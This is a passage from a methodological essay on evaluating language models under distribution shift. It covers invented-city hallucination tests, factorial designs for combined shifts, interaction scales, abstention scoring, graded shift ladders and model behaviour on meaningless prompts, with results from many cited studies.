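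The behavioural percentages should be calculated over only the statements that the models initially called true. The models initially called about 61% of the True city statements true, so the 36.3% amounts to 59% of the statements they could retract. With Fictional statements, the equivalent figure is 43%. Much of this effect may come from putting any 100 statements before the question. The study can't rule this out because it had no condition with ordinary true statements as context, and a tester who repeats the experiment should add one. The difference between Synthetic and Fictional is better evidence about familiarity. It is about 10 percentage points for cities and 2 to 3 points for the other two domains.

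### Errors that resemble knowledge

When a model makes an error about an invented city, it has no knowledge of that city to draw on. Errors about familiar subjects can come from associations the model has learned, as Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. For example, Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in text. A model can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the researchers count as correct, and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong because he was born in Honolulu.

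They gave 12,293 factual prompts to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the prompt's subject. To measure this, they blocked the model from passing information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt, and recorded how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

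Associated errors resembled correct recall inside the model. The same layers mattered for both, and their activations at the last token overlapped, while unassociated errors formed a separate cluster. The similarity is partly a result of defining the groups by their dependence on the subject, but the researchers also found it in other parts of the computation. The cutoff between the groups is somewhat arbitrary, because many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers.

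The practical consequence is large. The table gives AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

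A detector that works well on invented entities such as Norminsk may therefore miss misconceptions, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Associated errors made up 1% of Llama's answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of those about the most popular, which are probably the subjects users ask about most. The test therefore needs both invented entities and misconceptions.

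### Fabrication, deference and reasoning

The tester can distinguish fabrication from deference to a false premise by asking, in separate conversations, whether Norminsk exists and which country it is in. If the answers are "no" and "Russia", the model is deferring to the second question's assumption that the city exists. If they are "yes" and "Russia", the model has fabricated both claims.

These results are weak evidence about general reasoning. A model that guesses "Russia" for Norminsk may be reasoning well, and its fault is presenting a guess as a fact. Developers can also train a model to abstain without teaching it to reason better. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. Afterwards it refused 82% of new prompts of the unassociated kind, 28% of the associated kind and 29.5% of those it had previously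 answered correctly.

Supplying the missing facts in the prompt shows whether a model lacked them or failed to use them. If the prompt says that Norminsk is in Peru and the model then answers "Peru", it lacked only the fact. But when Zheng, Shao and colleagues used several retrieval methods to give Llama 3.1 8B facts about their invented events, it abstained on 72.5% of the questions despite having the relevant facts, and answered only 17.1% correctly.

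## Combining shifts in hybrid items

Real prompts often differ from the training data in several ways at once. Someone asking about an obscure village in a second language may also make typos, and tokenizers often split text in less common languages into unusually small pieces. One shift can worsen the effect of another. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* and found that typos generally did more damage in languages with little training text than in well-covered ones.

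A hybrid item is hard to interpret without its single-shift versions, because any of the shifts could have caused a wrong answer. An experiment in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) had the same problem. Models saw a claim either in a confident earlier reply from the assistant or in a message from a user who insisted on it. When the evidence was neutral, the insistent user raised abstention by 41.3 percentage points in one model, gpt-oss. But the user's message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the experiment could not show whether social pressure or the request for confirmation caused the rise.

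### An early study of mixed shifts

*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies detectors that flag unfamiliar texts so that a classifier can decline to label them. The detectors use RoBERTa, a small language model with 110 million parameters. One measures how far a text's activations in the original model lie from those of the training texts. Another does the same in a version fine-tuned to classify texts. The paper's own method, GNOME, puts the two distances on a common scale and averages them.

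The table gives the share of unfamiliar texts that each detector missed when it was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Detector | New source or style | New classes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.9% | 70.7% | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuned model | 81.0% | 33.9% | 32.3% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% | 13.0% |

Each single detector detected one kind of shift well and the other poorly. Chen and colleagues argue that this happens because fine-tuning erases general features of a text that the classifier does not need, such as its length. Length was a strong clue in one of their pairs, where the familiar film reviews averaged 19 tokens and the unfamiliar ones 230.

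The benchmarks in the last column pair texts from entirely different tasks, such as film reviews and image captions. Because these texts differ from those in the other columns, the results do not show that two shifts together are easier to detect than one. Chen and colleagues used the best-performing detector on each benchmark to infer which shift dominated. That is a reasonable guess, but they could not check it without versions of the same texts in which only the style or only the class had changed. A later image benchmark, *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), comes closer to this by applying the same style changes to familiar and new object classes.

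### Every combination on the same base item

The standard solution is a full factorial design, which tests every combination of shifts. Three shifts, each present or absent, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, called cells. The table shows them for the Surat question.

| Shifts present | Prompt | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| None | A clerk sorts postcards by country in a post office. The next card shows Surat. In which country is the city of Surat? | India |
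| Semantic | A clerk sorts postcards by country on the surface of the Sun. The next card shows Surat. In which country is the city of Surat? | India |
| Factual | The post office prompt with Norminsk in place of Surat | Abstention |
| Semantic and factual | The Sun prompt with Norminsk in place of Surat | Abstention |
| Token-level | The post office prompt about Surat in single characters | India |
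| Token-level and semantic | The Sun prompt about Surat in single characters | India |
| Token-level and factual | The post office prompt about Norminsk in single characters | Abstention |
| All three | The Sun prompt about Norminsk in single characters | Abstention |

The unshifted cell uses the post office story as a control for length. The names also need to match in length. *Contrastive Projection* (2026), a study of how models represent real and invented people, repeated one of its comparisons using names with the same number of tokens. Surat has five letters and Norminsk eight, so a well-known city such as Belgrade, which also has eight, would be a closer match in character count.

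Each shift must also be as strong in combination as it is alone. A fixed typo rate puts more errors into a longer prompt, so misspelling the same words of the question in every cell with typos is safer. Splitting the text into characters should come last, because it applies to the finished text.

A set of 100 base items with eight cells and ten runs per cell requires 8,000 replies. With more factors, testers can save money by using a fractional factorial design, which runs a balanced selection of the cells. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used 16 of the 32 possible combinations to test five changes to how a model is built. The drawback is aliasing, where testers cannot separate two effects using only the selected cells.

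Suppose a tester studying three shifts runs only four of the eight possible cells, the three with a single shift and the one with all three. To estimate the effect of the token-level shift, the tester compares the two cells that have it with the two that don't. But that comparison also includes the interaction between the semantic and factual shifts, and this aliasing means the tester can't separate the two effects. A tester who can't run all eight cells should drop one shift and run all four combinations of the other two.

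### Adding up the losses

An interaction is the difference between the result for a combination and the result that the separate effects predict. Consider these invented accuracies for a token-level and a semantic shift:

| | Ordinary meaning | Unusual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical tokens | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Single characters | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The token-level shift alone lowers accuracy by 0.10, and the semantic shift alone lowers it by 0.05. If the losses added up, accuracy with both shifts would be 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.75. It is 0.60, so the interaction is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. A negative interaction means that the combination lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the separate losses. One possible reason is that the model normally uses the context to work out badly split words, and the strange story makes the context less helpful.

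To isolate a three-way interaction, the tester has to subtract the three pairwise interactions as well as the baseline and the three separate effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which varied the output format, persona and urgency of programming prompts, defines its three-way interaction as the actual result minus only the baseline and the separate effects, so its figure also includes any pairwise interactions. Suppose a third shift always lowers accuracy by 0.05, whatever else is present. Accuracy with all three shifts is then 0.55, while the separate losses predict 0.70, so the paper's formula gives −0.15. All of that comes from the interaction between the first two shifts, and subtracting it leaves a three-way interaction of zero.

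### The choice of scale

A common alternative to adding losses in accuracy is to add them in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. On this scale, going from 0.98 to 0.99 is a much larger change than going from 0.50 to 0.51. The log-odds are 2.20 for the unshifted cell, 1.39 for the token-level cell and 1.73 for the semantic cell. Adding the two losses predicts 1.39 + 1.73 − 2.20 = 0.92, which converts back to an accuracy of about 0.72. The actual accuracy, 0.60, is still lower, but the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.12.

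In other cases the interaction changes sign depending on the scale. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulated a mentoring programme meant to stop employees from quitting. It reduced quitting from 46.0% to 32.1% among staff on site and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The reduction was larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger for remote staff in log-odds.

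Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that researchers measure the probability of a right answer but usually want to know about something underlying it, such as how much a person remembers. If they don't know how the two are related, most interactions are ambiguous, except for crossovers, where one factor reverses the direction of another's effect. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain that rescaling the results while preserving their order can remove any interaction except a crossover.

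In the invented example, each shift lowers accuracy whether or not the other is present, so there is no crossover. The interaction would disappear on a scale where going from 0.60 to 0.80 counted as much as going from 0.85 to 0.90. The data don't rule out such a scale, even if it seems contrived.

The best scale depends on the question. Accuracy is best for estimating how many extra wrong answers users will get. For claims about how the model processes text, it is safer to follow Rohrer and Arslan and report results on every scale that can be justified. Detecting an interaction also takes more items than detecting a single loss, because an interaction combines the errors of four results instead of two.

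### Floors

A floor effect occurs when a score has little room left to fall. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on four-option questions, 0.40 after one shift and 0.35 after another. Adding the losses predicts a score of −0.15 under both shifts, which is impossible. If the model ends up guessing, it scores 0.25 and the interaction is +0.40. The interaction is positive because accuracy has fallen to chance level, not because the shifts weaken each other's effects. The floor would also hide any real tendency of the shifts to worsen each other.

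Log-odds do not solve this floor problem, because they account for a minimum accuracy of 0, not a guessing score of 0.25. Subtracting the guessing score first helps only if accuracy is still above chance. It is better to weaken both shifts until each alone lowers accuracy modestly, so that accuracy can fall further when they are combined.

### Experiments that cross two shifts

Few published experiments test two shifts both separately and together on the same items. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* comes closest. It used a program to rewrite benchmark questions in the style of beginners in English with eight native languages, then added typos to the original and rewritten versions. The table gives accuracy on the MMLU exam questions at the highest typo rate, averaged over the eight languages. The last column uses unrounded figures.

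| Model | Clean | Beginner's English | Typos | Both, predicted by adding | Both, actual | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 70.4% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 66.0% | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 67.2% | 77.3% | 60.9% | 62.7% | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 49.8% | 50.9% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2% | 48.6% | 50.1% | 29.5% | 42.2% | +12.8 |

For three of the models, adding the losses from each change predicts the combined loss almost exactly. The paper's text reports an interaction of about 11 points for ChatGPT-5.2, averaged over typo rates, but the average calculated from its own accuracy figures is near zero. Llama is the exception, which the researchers attribute to saturation, meaning that after one change has lowered accuracy, another lowers it only a little more.

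The floor set by guessing explains only part of this. If we subtract the guessing score of 25% and add the losses in log-odds, the prediction for Llama rises to about 35%, still well below the actual 42.2%. Memorisation could explain more. The mildest typos lowered Llama's score by 10.5 points on the original questions but by only about 1 point on the rewritten ones. If Llama had partly memorised the original wording, either change alone could remove that advantage, so combining them would not remove it twice. Llama's clean score could also be wrong, since it is identical to Qwen's, and any error in it would shift the interaction by the same amount.

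The pattern also depends on the task, so an interaction found on one benchmark may not hold on another. On school maths problems, the average interaction was close to zero. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that GPT-4o graded, the combination was worse than additive for ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek but better than additive for Qwen.

Both changes in this experiment alter a question's form and are meant to preserve its meaning, so the experiment doesn't test how a token-level shift combines with a semantic one. The rewriting may sometimes have changed the meaning, though. A 15-point loss is large for a model as strong as ChatGPT-5.2, and simplifying an exam question for beginners could remove technical terms that the question needs.

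*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tests language models on classic psychology experiments, such as Asch's study of conformity, and varies two sources of familiarity independently. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task, and the content is either the textbook version or an invented equivalent, with strings of symbols to match in place of Asch's lines. Combining these conditions with three personas gives 12 cells, each run with 20 random seeds. The design can separate a model's response to the experiment's name from its response to the familiar materials.

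In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 100,000 image classifiers. Two or three shifts together usually lowered accuracy more than one did, but adding other shifts to the hardest one tended to lower it only slightly further. In that hardest shift, a feature such as background colour was correlated with the correct label in training but not in the test. This resembles Llama's result, although image classifiers trained on small data sets may be a poor guide to chatbots.

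### When the correct response changes

Combining another shift with a factual shift changes the correct response from an answer to an abstention, so a single accuracy score then measures two different abilities. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models on a scale of increasing severity. Accuracy fell gradually through the first four levels and dropped sharply at the fifth, where the strongest model, o4-mini, scored 0.65, compared with 0.98 on unaltered questions. But the fifth level included questions with impossible premises, on which every model failed almost completely. The sharp drop therefore reflects the new kind of task at least as much as the greater severity.

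The next table shows the problem in a hybrid test with invented results for 100 real cities and 100 invented ones.

| City and tokens | Right country | Wrong country | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, canonical | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Real, single characters | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Invented, canonical | – | 40 | 60 |
| Invented, single characters | – | 30 | 70 |

If we count every correct response, splitting the text lowers the score for real cities from 0.90 to 0.70 and raises it for invented ones from 0.60 to 0.70. Adding the separate losses predicts 0.40 for invented cities in split text, so the interaction is +0.30. This crossover interaction is an artefact of the scoring, because splitting the text makes the model abstain more on both kinds of city, and abstention counts as a failure for real cities and a success for invented ones.

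The abstention rate is a better basis for comparison because it has the same meaning in all four cells. The gap in abstention between invented and real cities measures how well the model tells them apart. This gap is 60 − 4 = 56 points with canonical tokens and 70 − 25 = 45 points with single characters, so after the split the model abstains more but distinguishes the two kinds of city less well. The share of wrong countries is also worth reporting, since it is defined in every cell.

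The real cities are essential because models often abstain on questions that have answers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models abstained on 85.1% of the questions whose correct label was "Unknown", but also on 34.5% of those that had an answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the correct option. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing that option raised abstention in every model, but significantly in only two.

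### Two reasons to abstain

When the Norminsk question is split into single characters, the model may answer "I don't know" because it identified the city as unknown or because it failed to read the text. The real cities help to estimate how often each happens. In the invented results, splitting the text reduced the number of real cities for which the model named a country from 96 to 75, or 78% of the original figure. If unreadable text has the same proportional effect on invented cities, the number of countries named should fall from 40 to about 31, giving 69 abstentions. The actual figure in the hybrid test is 70, which is about what we would expect if unreadable text and unknown cities cause abstention independently.

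The prediction also depends on the scale: adding the changes in the abstention rate gives 81 abstentions, and adding them in log-odds gives 92. On either scale, 70 abstentions would count as an interaction. The prediction of 69 has the advantage of following from a stated account of why the model abstains, but that account could be wrong. For example, a misread name may lead the model to guess more often than to abstain.

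The wording of each reply gives more direct evidence. "I know of no city called Norminsk" shows that the model read the name, while "I can't make out the text" shows that it had trouble reading. A bare "I don't know" could mean either, but the copying check for token-level shifts can help distinguish them. The tester can then take the invented names that the model copied correctly and compare how often it abstains when they are split into single characters and when they are in canonical tokens. The same names should be used in both conditions because names that are easy to copy may also look more like real cities, which could make the model more likely to name a country.

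## Arranging the levels from in-distribution to fully out-of-distribution

When arranging test items into levels, it is safer to fix the two ends of the spectrum first, build a separate series of levels for each kind of shift, measure every item, and only then decide which levels to keep. Researchers often sort items by eye instead, calling some "near" the training data and others "far" from it. This is quick, but an item that looks strange to a person may be close to the reference distribution by the relevant measure.

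### The two ends

The plainly worded base items that the model answers reliably are at the in-distribution end, along with the post office story, which controls for length.

The input at the other end has no recoverable task, meaning that neither a person nor a model could work out what the user wants. Shuffling the letters within each word of the Surat question would not be enough to produce such input. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) found that GPT-4 could restore sentences with scrambled words and answer questions about scrambled passages, even though scrambling drastically changes the tokens. *Word Form Matters* (2025) compared models' activations for scrambled and original words layer by layer and found that the models gradually recovered the meaning, though less completely as the scrambling increased. Scrambling is therefore useful for creating a series of increasing token-level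 shifts, but not for removing the task entirely.

The tester can avoid this problem by generating strings from random letters or invented syllables, so that there is no original question to recover. As a check, a capable model can try several times to guess what question each string might contain. If its guesses agree, the tester should discard the string.

Lacking a task is different from being unfamiliar, and an input at the fully out-of-distribution end should be both rare in the reference distribution and impossible to act on. The prompt "The" doesn't belong there because, although it contains no task, it is among the most familiar strings in English. "Write a random sequence of letters" doesn't belong there either, because its task is clear.

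Even the top levels of the ladders have a correct response, so the ladders don't reach the fully out-of-distribution end. The meaningless strings are a point of comparison outside the ladders.

### One control setting per ladder

Each series of levels should vary one property and hold the rest fixed. For example, *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) varies the number of steps in a task where a model applies a chain of operations to a string of symbols. The test chains have 3, 5, 7 or 9 steps, with 500 new examples of each length. The multi-step chains in training had only 3 or 5 steps, so the 7- and 9-step tests fall outside the training range.

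For the Surat question, the token-level setting can be the length ratio, which the tester controls by skipping merges in the tokenizer. The semantic setting can be where the clerk works, ranging from an improbable place to an inconceivable one. The factual setting can be how often the city's name occurs in an open corpus, falling to zero for an invented name. Altered facts and later events need separate ladders because they have different correct responses and settings. For later events, the natural setting is the number of months after the training cutoff.

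Testing at only one shifted level cannot show how performance declines as the shift grows, and it can mislead testers about what helps. *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, has an easier and a harder out-of-distribution set. For three models, a prompt to reason step by step raised accuracy by about 10% on the harder set but lowered it by 2–3% on the easier one.

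The scoring method must also distinguish degrees of error. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on two operations: moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and moving the first letter of the string to the end. Applying both in that order turns APPL into NCCY and then CCYN. The table shows how the models did on pairs of operations at four distances from their training data. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the model's output into the correct one, as a share of its length.

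| Test pair | Exactly right | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 100% | 0 |
| New pair of operations that the model had seen in other pairs | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Partly new | 0% | 0.17 |
| Entirely new | 0% | 0.30 |

Exact-match scoring stops distinguishing the levels after the first step, but edit distance still separates them. For the Surat question, the probability the model assigns to "India" can also separate them. The experiment is less useful as a template for building levels, because Zhao and colleagues changed what the models trained on and kept the test much the same, while a tester with a finished chatbot can only change the test.

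### Checking the order

After building the ladders, the tester measures each item's distance from the reference, using a measure suited to its kind of shift. A simple way to check the order of two neighbouring levels is to calculate the share of base items whose higher-level version has the larger measured distance. This share is 100% if the levels are perfectly ordered and about 50% if they are indistinguishable.

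Suppose the cities at the first factual level are rarer than those in the base items in 196 of 200 cases, but the cities at the second level are rarer than those at the first in only 120 of 200. The second level then overlaps heavily with the first, so the tester should find rarer cities for it or merge the two. Any threshold for acceptable overlap, such as 90% of cases in the right order, is somewhat arbitrary, so it is best to choose it before measuring.

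Sometimes a measure fails to separate two levels that are distinct. The clerk on the Sun and the clerk inside a square root would overlap on a likelihood scale, although people can usually tell impossible events from inconceivable ones. The tester can keep both levels without claiming that the step between them is the same size as the previous one.

The accuracy of the model under test must play no part in these decisions. If the tester drops every level at which accuracy goes up, the remaining levels will show a steady decline whatever the model does. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) graded questions by how badly the model answered them before fine-tuning. That suited a study of how fine-tuning changes a model's answers to questions it has no knowledge of, but it would be circular in a graded test of distribution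 shift.

### Near, far and out of order

Earlier work usually splits OOD data into two or three levels. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes far OOD as data from an entirely different domain, such as vehicles for a model trained on animals. Near OOD is data from unseen categories that are close in meaning, such as new breeds of dog. A "fine-grained" level covers subtler differences, such as medical conditions that look alike.

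Baran and colleagues applied such a split to text and set the levels by human intuition. They trained a classifier on news headlines about seven topics, then tested eight methods of detecting unfamiliar texts. The table gives AUROC for two of them, one based on the distance to the most similar training texts and the other on the classifier's confidence.

| Level | Unfamiliar texts | Distance | Confidence |
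|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Headlines on other topics | 0.801 | 0.742 |
| Near | Tweets | 0.929 | 0.748 |
| Far | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.964 | 0.842 |
| Far | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.998 | 0.966 |
| Far | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.995 | 0.953 |
| Distinct | Texts in other languages | 0.996 | 0.951 |
| Distinct | Random words from headlines on other topics | 0.887 | 0.805 |
| Distinct | Random words from headlines on the training topics | 0.676 | 0.590 |

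The last row is badly out of order. All eight methods were worse at detecting random words than either of the near sets, though most people would call a string of random words stranger than a headline about a new topic. Baran and colleagues attribute this to the model treating a text largely as an unordered bag of words, since random words from sports headlines are still mostly words about sport.

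A label such as "distinct" is therefore incomplete without the measure that justifies it. The random headlines aren't necessarily closer to the training data, since perplexity, which depends on word order, would probably put them much further away. Text length may also have helped create the far level. The IMDB reviews average 231 words and the Yelp reviews 133, against about ten for the headlines. The SST-2 texts are as short as the headlines, and they were the hardest of the far sets to detect.

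### Why the ladders stay separate

The items can't all be ordered on one line, from the base question to the strangest hybrid, because the ladders have different units. For example, we can't tell from a length ratio of 2.5 whether it is a larger or smaller shift than sending the clerk to the Sun.

The best precedent for separate scales comes from research on images. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to the sorites paradox. No particular distance makes a familiar image unfamiliar, just as no particular number of lost grains stops a heap from being a heap. The researchers therefore measured how far each image had shifted instead of labeling it OOD or not, using one scale for its content (semantic shift) and another for its style (covariate shift).

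They used CLIP, a model that gives images and texts comparable embeddings. Using texts in which the object and the style varied independently, they learned a transformation that puts object information in one half of the embedding and style information in the other. They then measured each half's distance from similar images in ImageNet-1K, the reference set. The separation worked well but not perfectly. The object half alone identified 67.5% of the reference images, against 70.1% for the full embedding, while the style half identified 7.3%.

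Eight levels of semantic distance and eight of style distance form a grid of 64 cells, which together hold 11.6 million images. For most of the eight detection methods, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest semantic level to the highest and changed little with style. The AUROC of two methods, GradNorm and RankFeat, hardly changed with the semantic level either. A single scale combining semantic and style distance would have hidden these differences.

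The effect of style changed direction between two sets of images. On these images, the nearest-neighbour method did worse as style became more unusual (a correlation of −0.93 between level and AUROC). On a second, computer-generated set, which included bolder styles such as paper cut-outs, it did better (0.92). Long and colleagues suggest that mild changes of style make the object harder to recognise, while extreme ones are conspicuous enough to make the image easier to detect, though the generated images may also differ in other ways. Either way, a slope measured on one part of a ladder may not hold further along it, so it is a poor basis for converting steps on one ladder into steps on another.

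The grid also shows that collecting items instead of writing them can leave some cells nearly empty. The fullest cell held 840,241 images. The cell with the strangest objects and the most ordinary style held 898, and the opposite corner held none, because unusual objects and unusual styles tend to occur together. A tester who makes every shifted version from a base item can fill any cell the design requires.

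Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) offer good evidence in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* that no single order holds for every language model. They fine-tuned open models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other data sets. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family on two of these data sets. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | SciTail | PAWS |
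|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 60.7% | 69.6% |

Judging from OPT, we would put PAWS at the far end and SciTail much nearer. OLMo 2 gives the opposite order, although both models had trained on the same 128 examples. Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether results on different test sets rise and fall together during fine-tuning. Better models tend to do better everywhere, so they first predicted each score from accuracy on the familiar data and kept only the difference:

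e = actual OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from in-distribution accuracy

They then correlated these differences between test sets. Some pairs of test sets were positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, with no clear pattern by model size or training data. The study covers one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so larger models could be more consistent.

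Placing all the ladders on a common line would be reasonable if someone showed that one measure orders the levels correctly on every ladder, and that equal scores on different ladders mean equally unusual items. Perplexity fails the first condition, since translation into French hardly raised it. The measures Seegmiller and Preum used compare whole collections of prompts, so they can describe a level but cannot place a single item on the line.

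*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) used another candidate measure on both images and text. A small classifier was trained to tell the test data from the training data. Its average score is 0.5 if it cannot separate them and 1 if it always can. The score measures how easy a shift is to spot, which is a problem for a test set like this one. A classifier could score close to 1 on one level by learning that every item contains the words "square root", and it would also score close to 1 on text in single characters. Both levels would appear equally far from the training data only because the score cannot go above 1.

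Zhao and colleagues combine changes in task, length and format into one measure of total shift, but they assume only that the total rises with each part. Placing these changes on a common line would require an estimate of how many extra letters equal one new operation, which they don't give.

The alternative is a profile that plots a separate curve for each kind of shift, each with its own units on the horizontal axis. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 50% along the token-level ladder and stays at 90% along the semantic one, while another does the reverse. If the tester pools the ladders, both models end at 70% and look identical. The profile shows the difference, which matters to anyone choosing between them.

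### What models do with meaningless input

Accuracy has no meaning at the fully out-of-distribution end, because a string of random letters has no right answer. A tester may prefer a model that asks what the user meant, but that preference is about good manners rather than correctness. Tests at this end can show a model's default behaviour, meaning what it does when the prompt gives it no usable information.

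Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, asked whether a model with nothing meaningful to predict treats all tokens as about equally likely. The measure, entropic deviation, is

ED = 1 − H(p) / log V,  where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pᵢ is the probability of token i. The result is 0 if every token is equally likely and 1 if the model is certain of the next token.

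The study covers seven models, nine categories of prompt and 31,200 generated texts of about 500 tokens each. Four categories are ordinary text, and five have little or no meaning. Only four of the models received prompts from those five categories: three transformers (the design behind most chatbots) and Mamba2, which has a different design.

| Prompt | Average of three transformers | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|
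| Random characters | 0.268 | 0.540 |
| Nonsense syllables | 0.286 | 0.535 |
| Request for random output | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| Stub such as "The" | 0.312 | 0.659 |
| Empty prompt | 0.314 | 0.704 |
| Ordinary text | 0.338 | 0.670 |

The deviation did not come close to 0 in any category. Its average over the five categories with little or no meaning was 87% to 93% of the value for ordinary text, depending on the model. Hryszko concludes that most of the concentration comes from the model's weights and little of it from the prompt.

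Any trained model's outputs should stay far from uniform, so that result is believable, but the reported sizes of the deviation are much harder to believe. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) describes concentration by a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Qwen's deviation of 0.333 on ordinary text, with a vocabulary of 152,000, converts to about 2,900 equally likely tokens at every step, far more than there are in fluent text. Hryszko also suggests a comparison with Zipf's law, by which the tenth most common token is a tenth as frequent as the most common, but does not carry it out. For 150,000 tokens, the law gives a deviation of 0.31. A program that picks tokens only by their overall frequency could not write coherent sentences, yet the transformers were about as concentrated as such a program by this measure.

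The spread of the values is also suspicious. A quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.34 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.47, which it reaches only if every value is 0 or 1. The transformers' standard deviation within a text averaged 0.44, so at most positions the recorded probabilities must have been either concentrated almost entirely on one token or spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. The program may well have recorded them incorrectly, which could also have made the ordinary and meaningless prompts look more alike than they are.

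After the first token, the model is continuing its own text, so an average over 500 tokens mostly measures how it follows its own output. A tester who wants to know how the model reacts to the meaningless string itself should record the probabilities for the first token separately.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts from 16 open models. They used 36 short prompts without a topic, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark, and left out the markers that separate a user's turn from the reply. The content varied by model family. GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, Llama wrote more fiction and other literary text than the other families, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

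These habits don't reliably indicate ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but Kwon and Zou note that it is not necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. The habits also depend on the format, since models often asked what the user wanted when the usual markers were in place. The meaningless strings should therefore go to the model in exactly the same format as the rest of the test.

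Default behaviour also affects results at the upper levels of the ladders. Kang and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less familiar, the predictions of image and text classifiers drifted towards one constant answer, roughly the best guess for someone who had not seen the input. Only one of their eight data sets was text. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that other networks give increasingly extreme outputs, and that the constant answer is in one respect more dangerous because it looks plausible.

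The 2024 experiments show where such a default can come from. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on four-option exam questions. When the correct answers to the questions it found unfamiliar were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, its answers to unfamiliar test questions drifted towards an even spread. When those correct answers were all B or C, its answers drifted towards B and C. Rewards had a similar effect. When a right answer scored 2 points and both a wrong answer and an abstention scored −3, the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0 instead, it learned to abstain. A blind guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

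If a model tends to default to "India" when confused, it will seem to read single characters perfectly on the Surat question. The base items should therefore have answers spread over many countries. The tester can also find the model's default answer by adding "Reply with the name of one country" to some meaningless strings. These prompts belong in a separate group because they contain an instruction.

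The meaningless strings at the far end also help to interpret failures on the token-level ladder. Suppose the model asks for clarification on 90% of these strings, 2% of the base items and 40% of the questions in single characters. It probably treated many of the single-character questions as noise. If it instead confidently names a wrong country, it has interpreted the text as a question, but perhaps not the right one.

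### A design with 2,800 prompts

The table shows a full test, using the Surat item as the example. Each ladder has its own letter so that readers don't take T2 and S2 to be equally far out of distribution.

| Level | Setting | Prompt | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary story, canonical tokens, well-known city | A clerk sorts postcards by country in a post office. The next card shows Surat. In which country is the city of Surat? | India |
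| T1 | About 1.5 times the canonical number of tokens | The clean prompt, recut | India |
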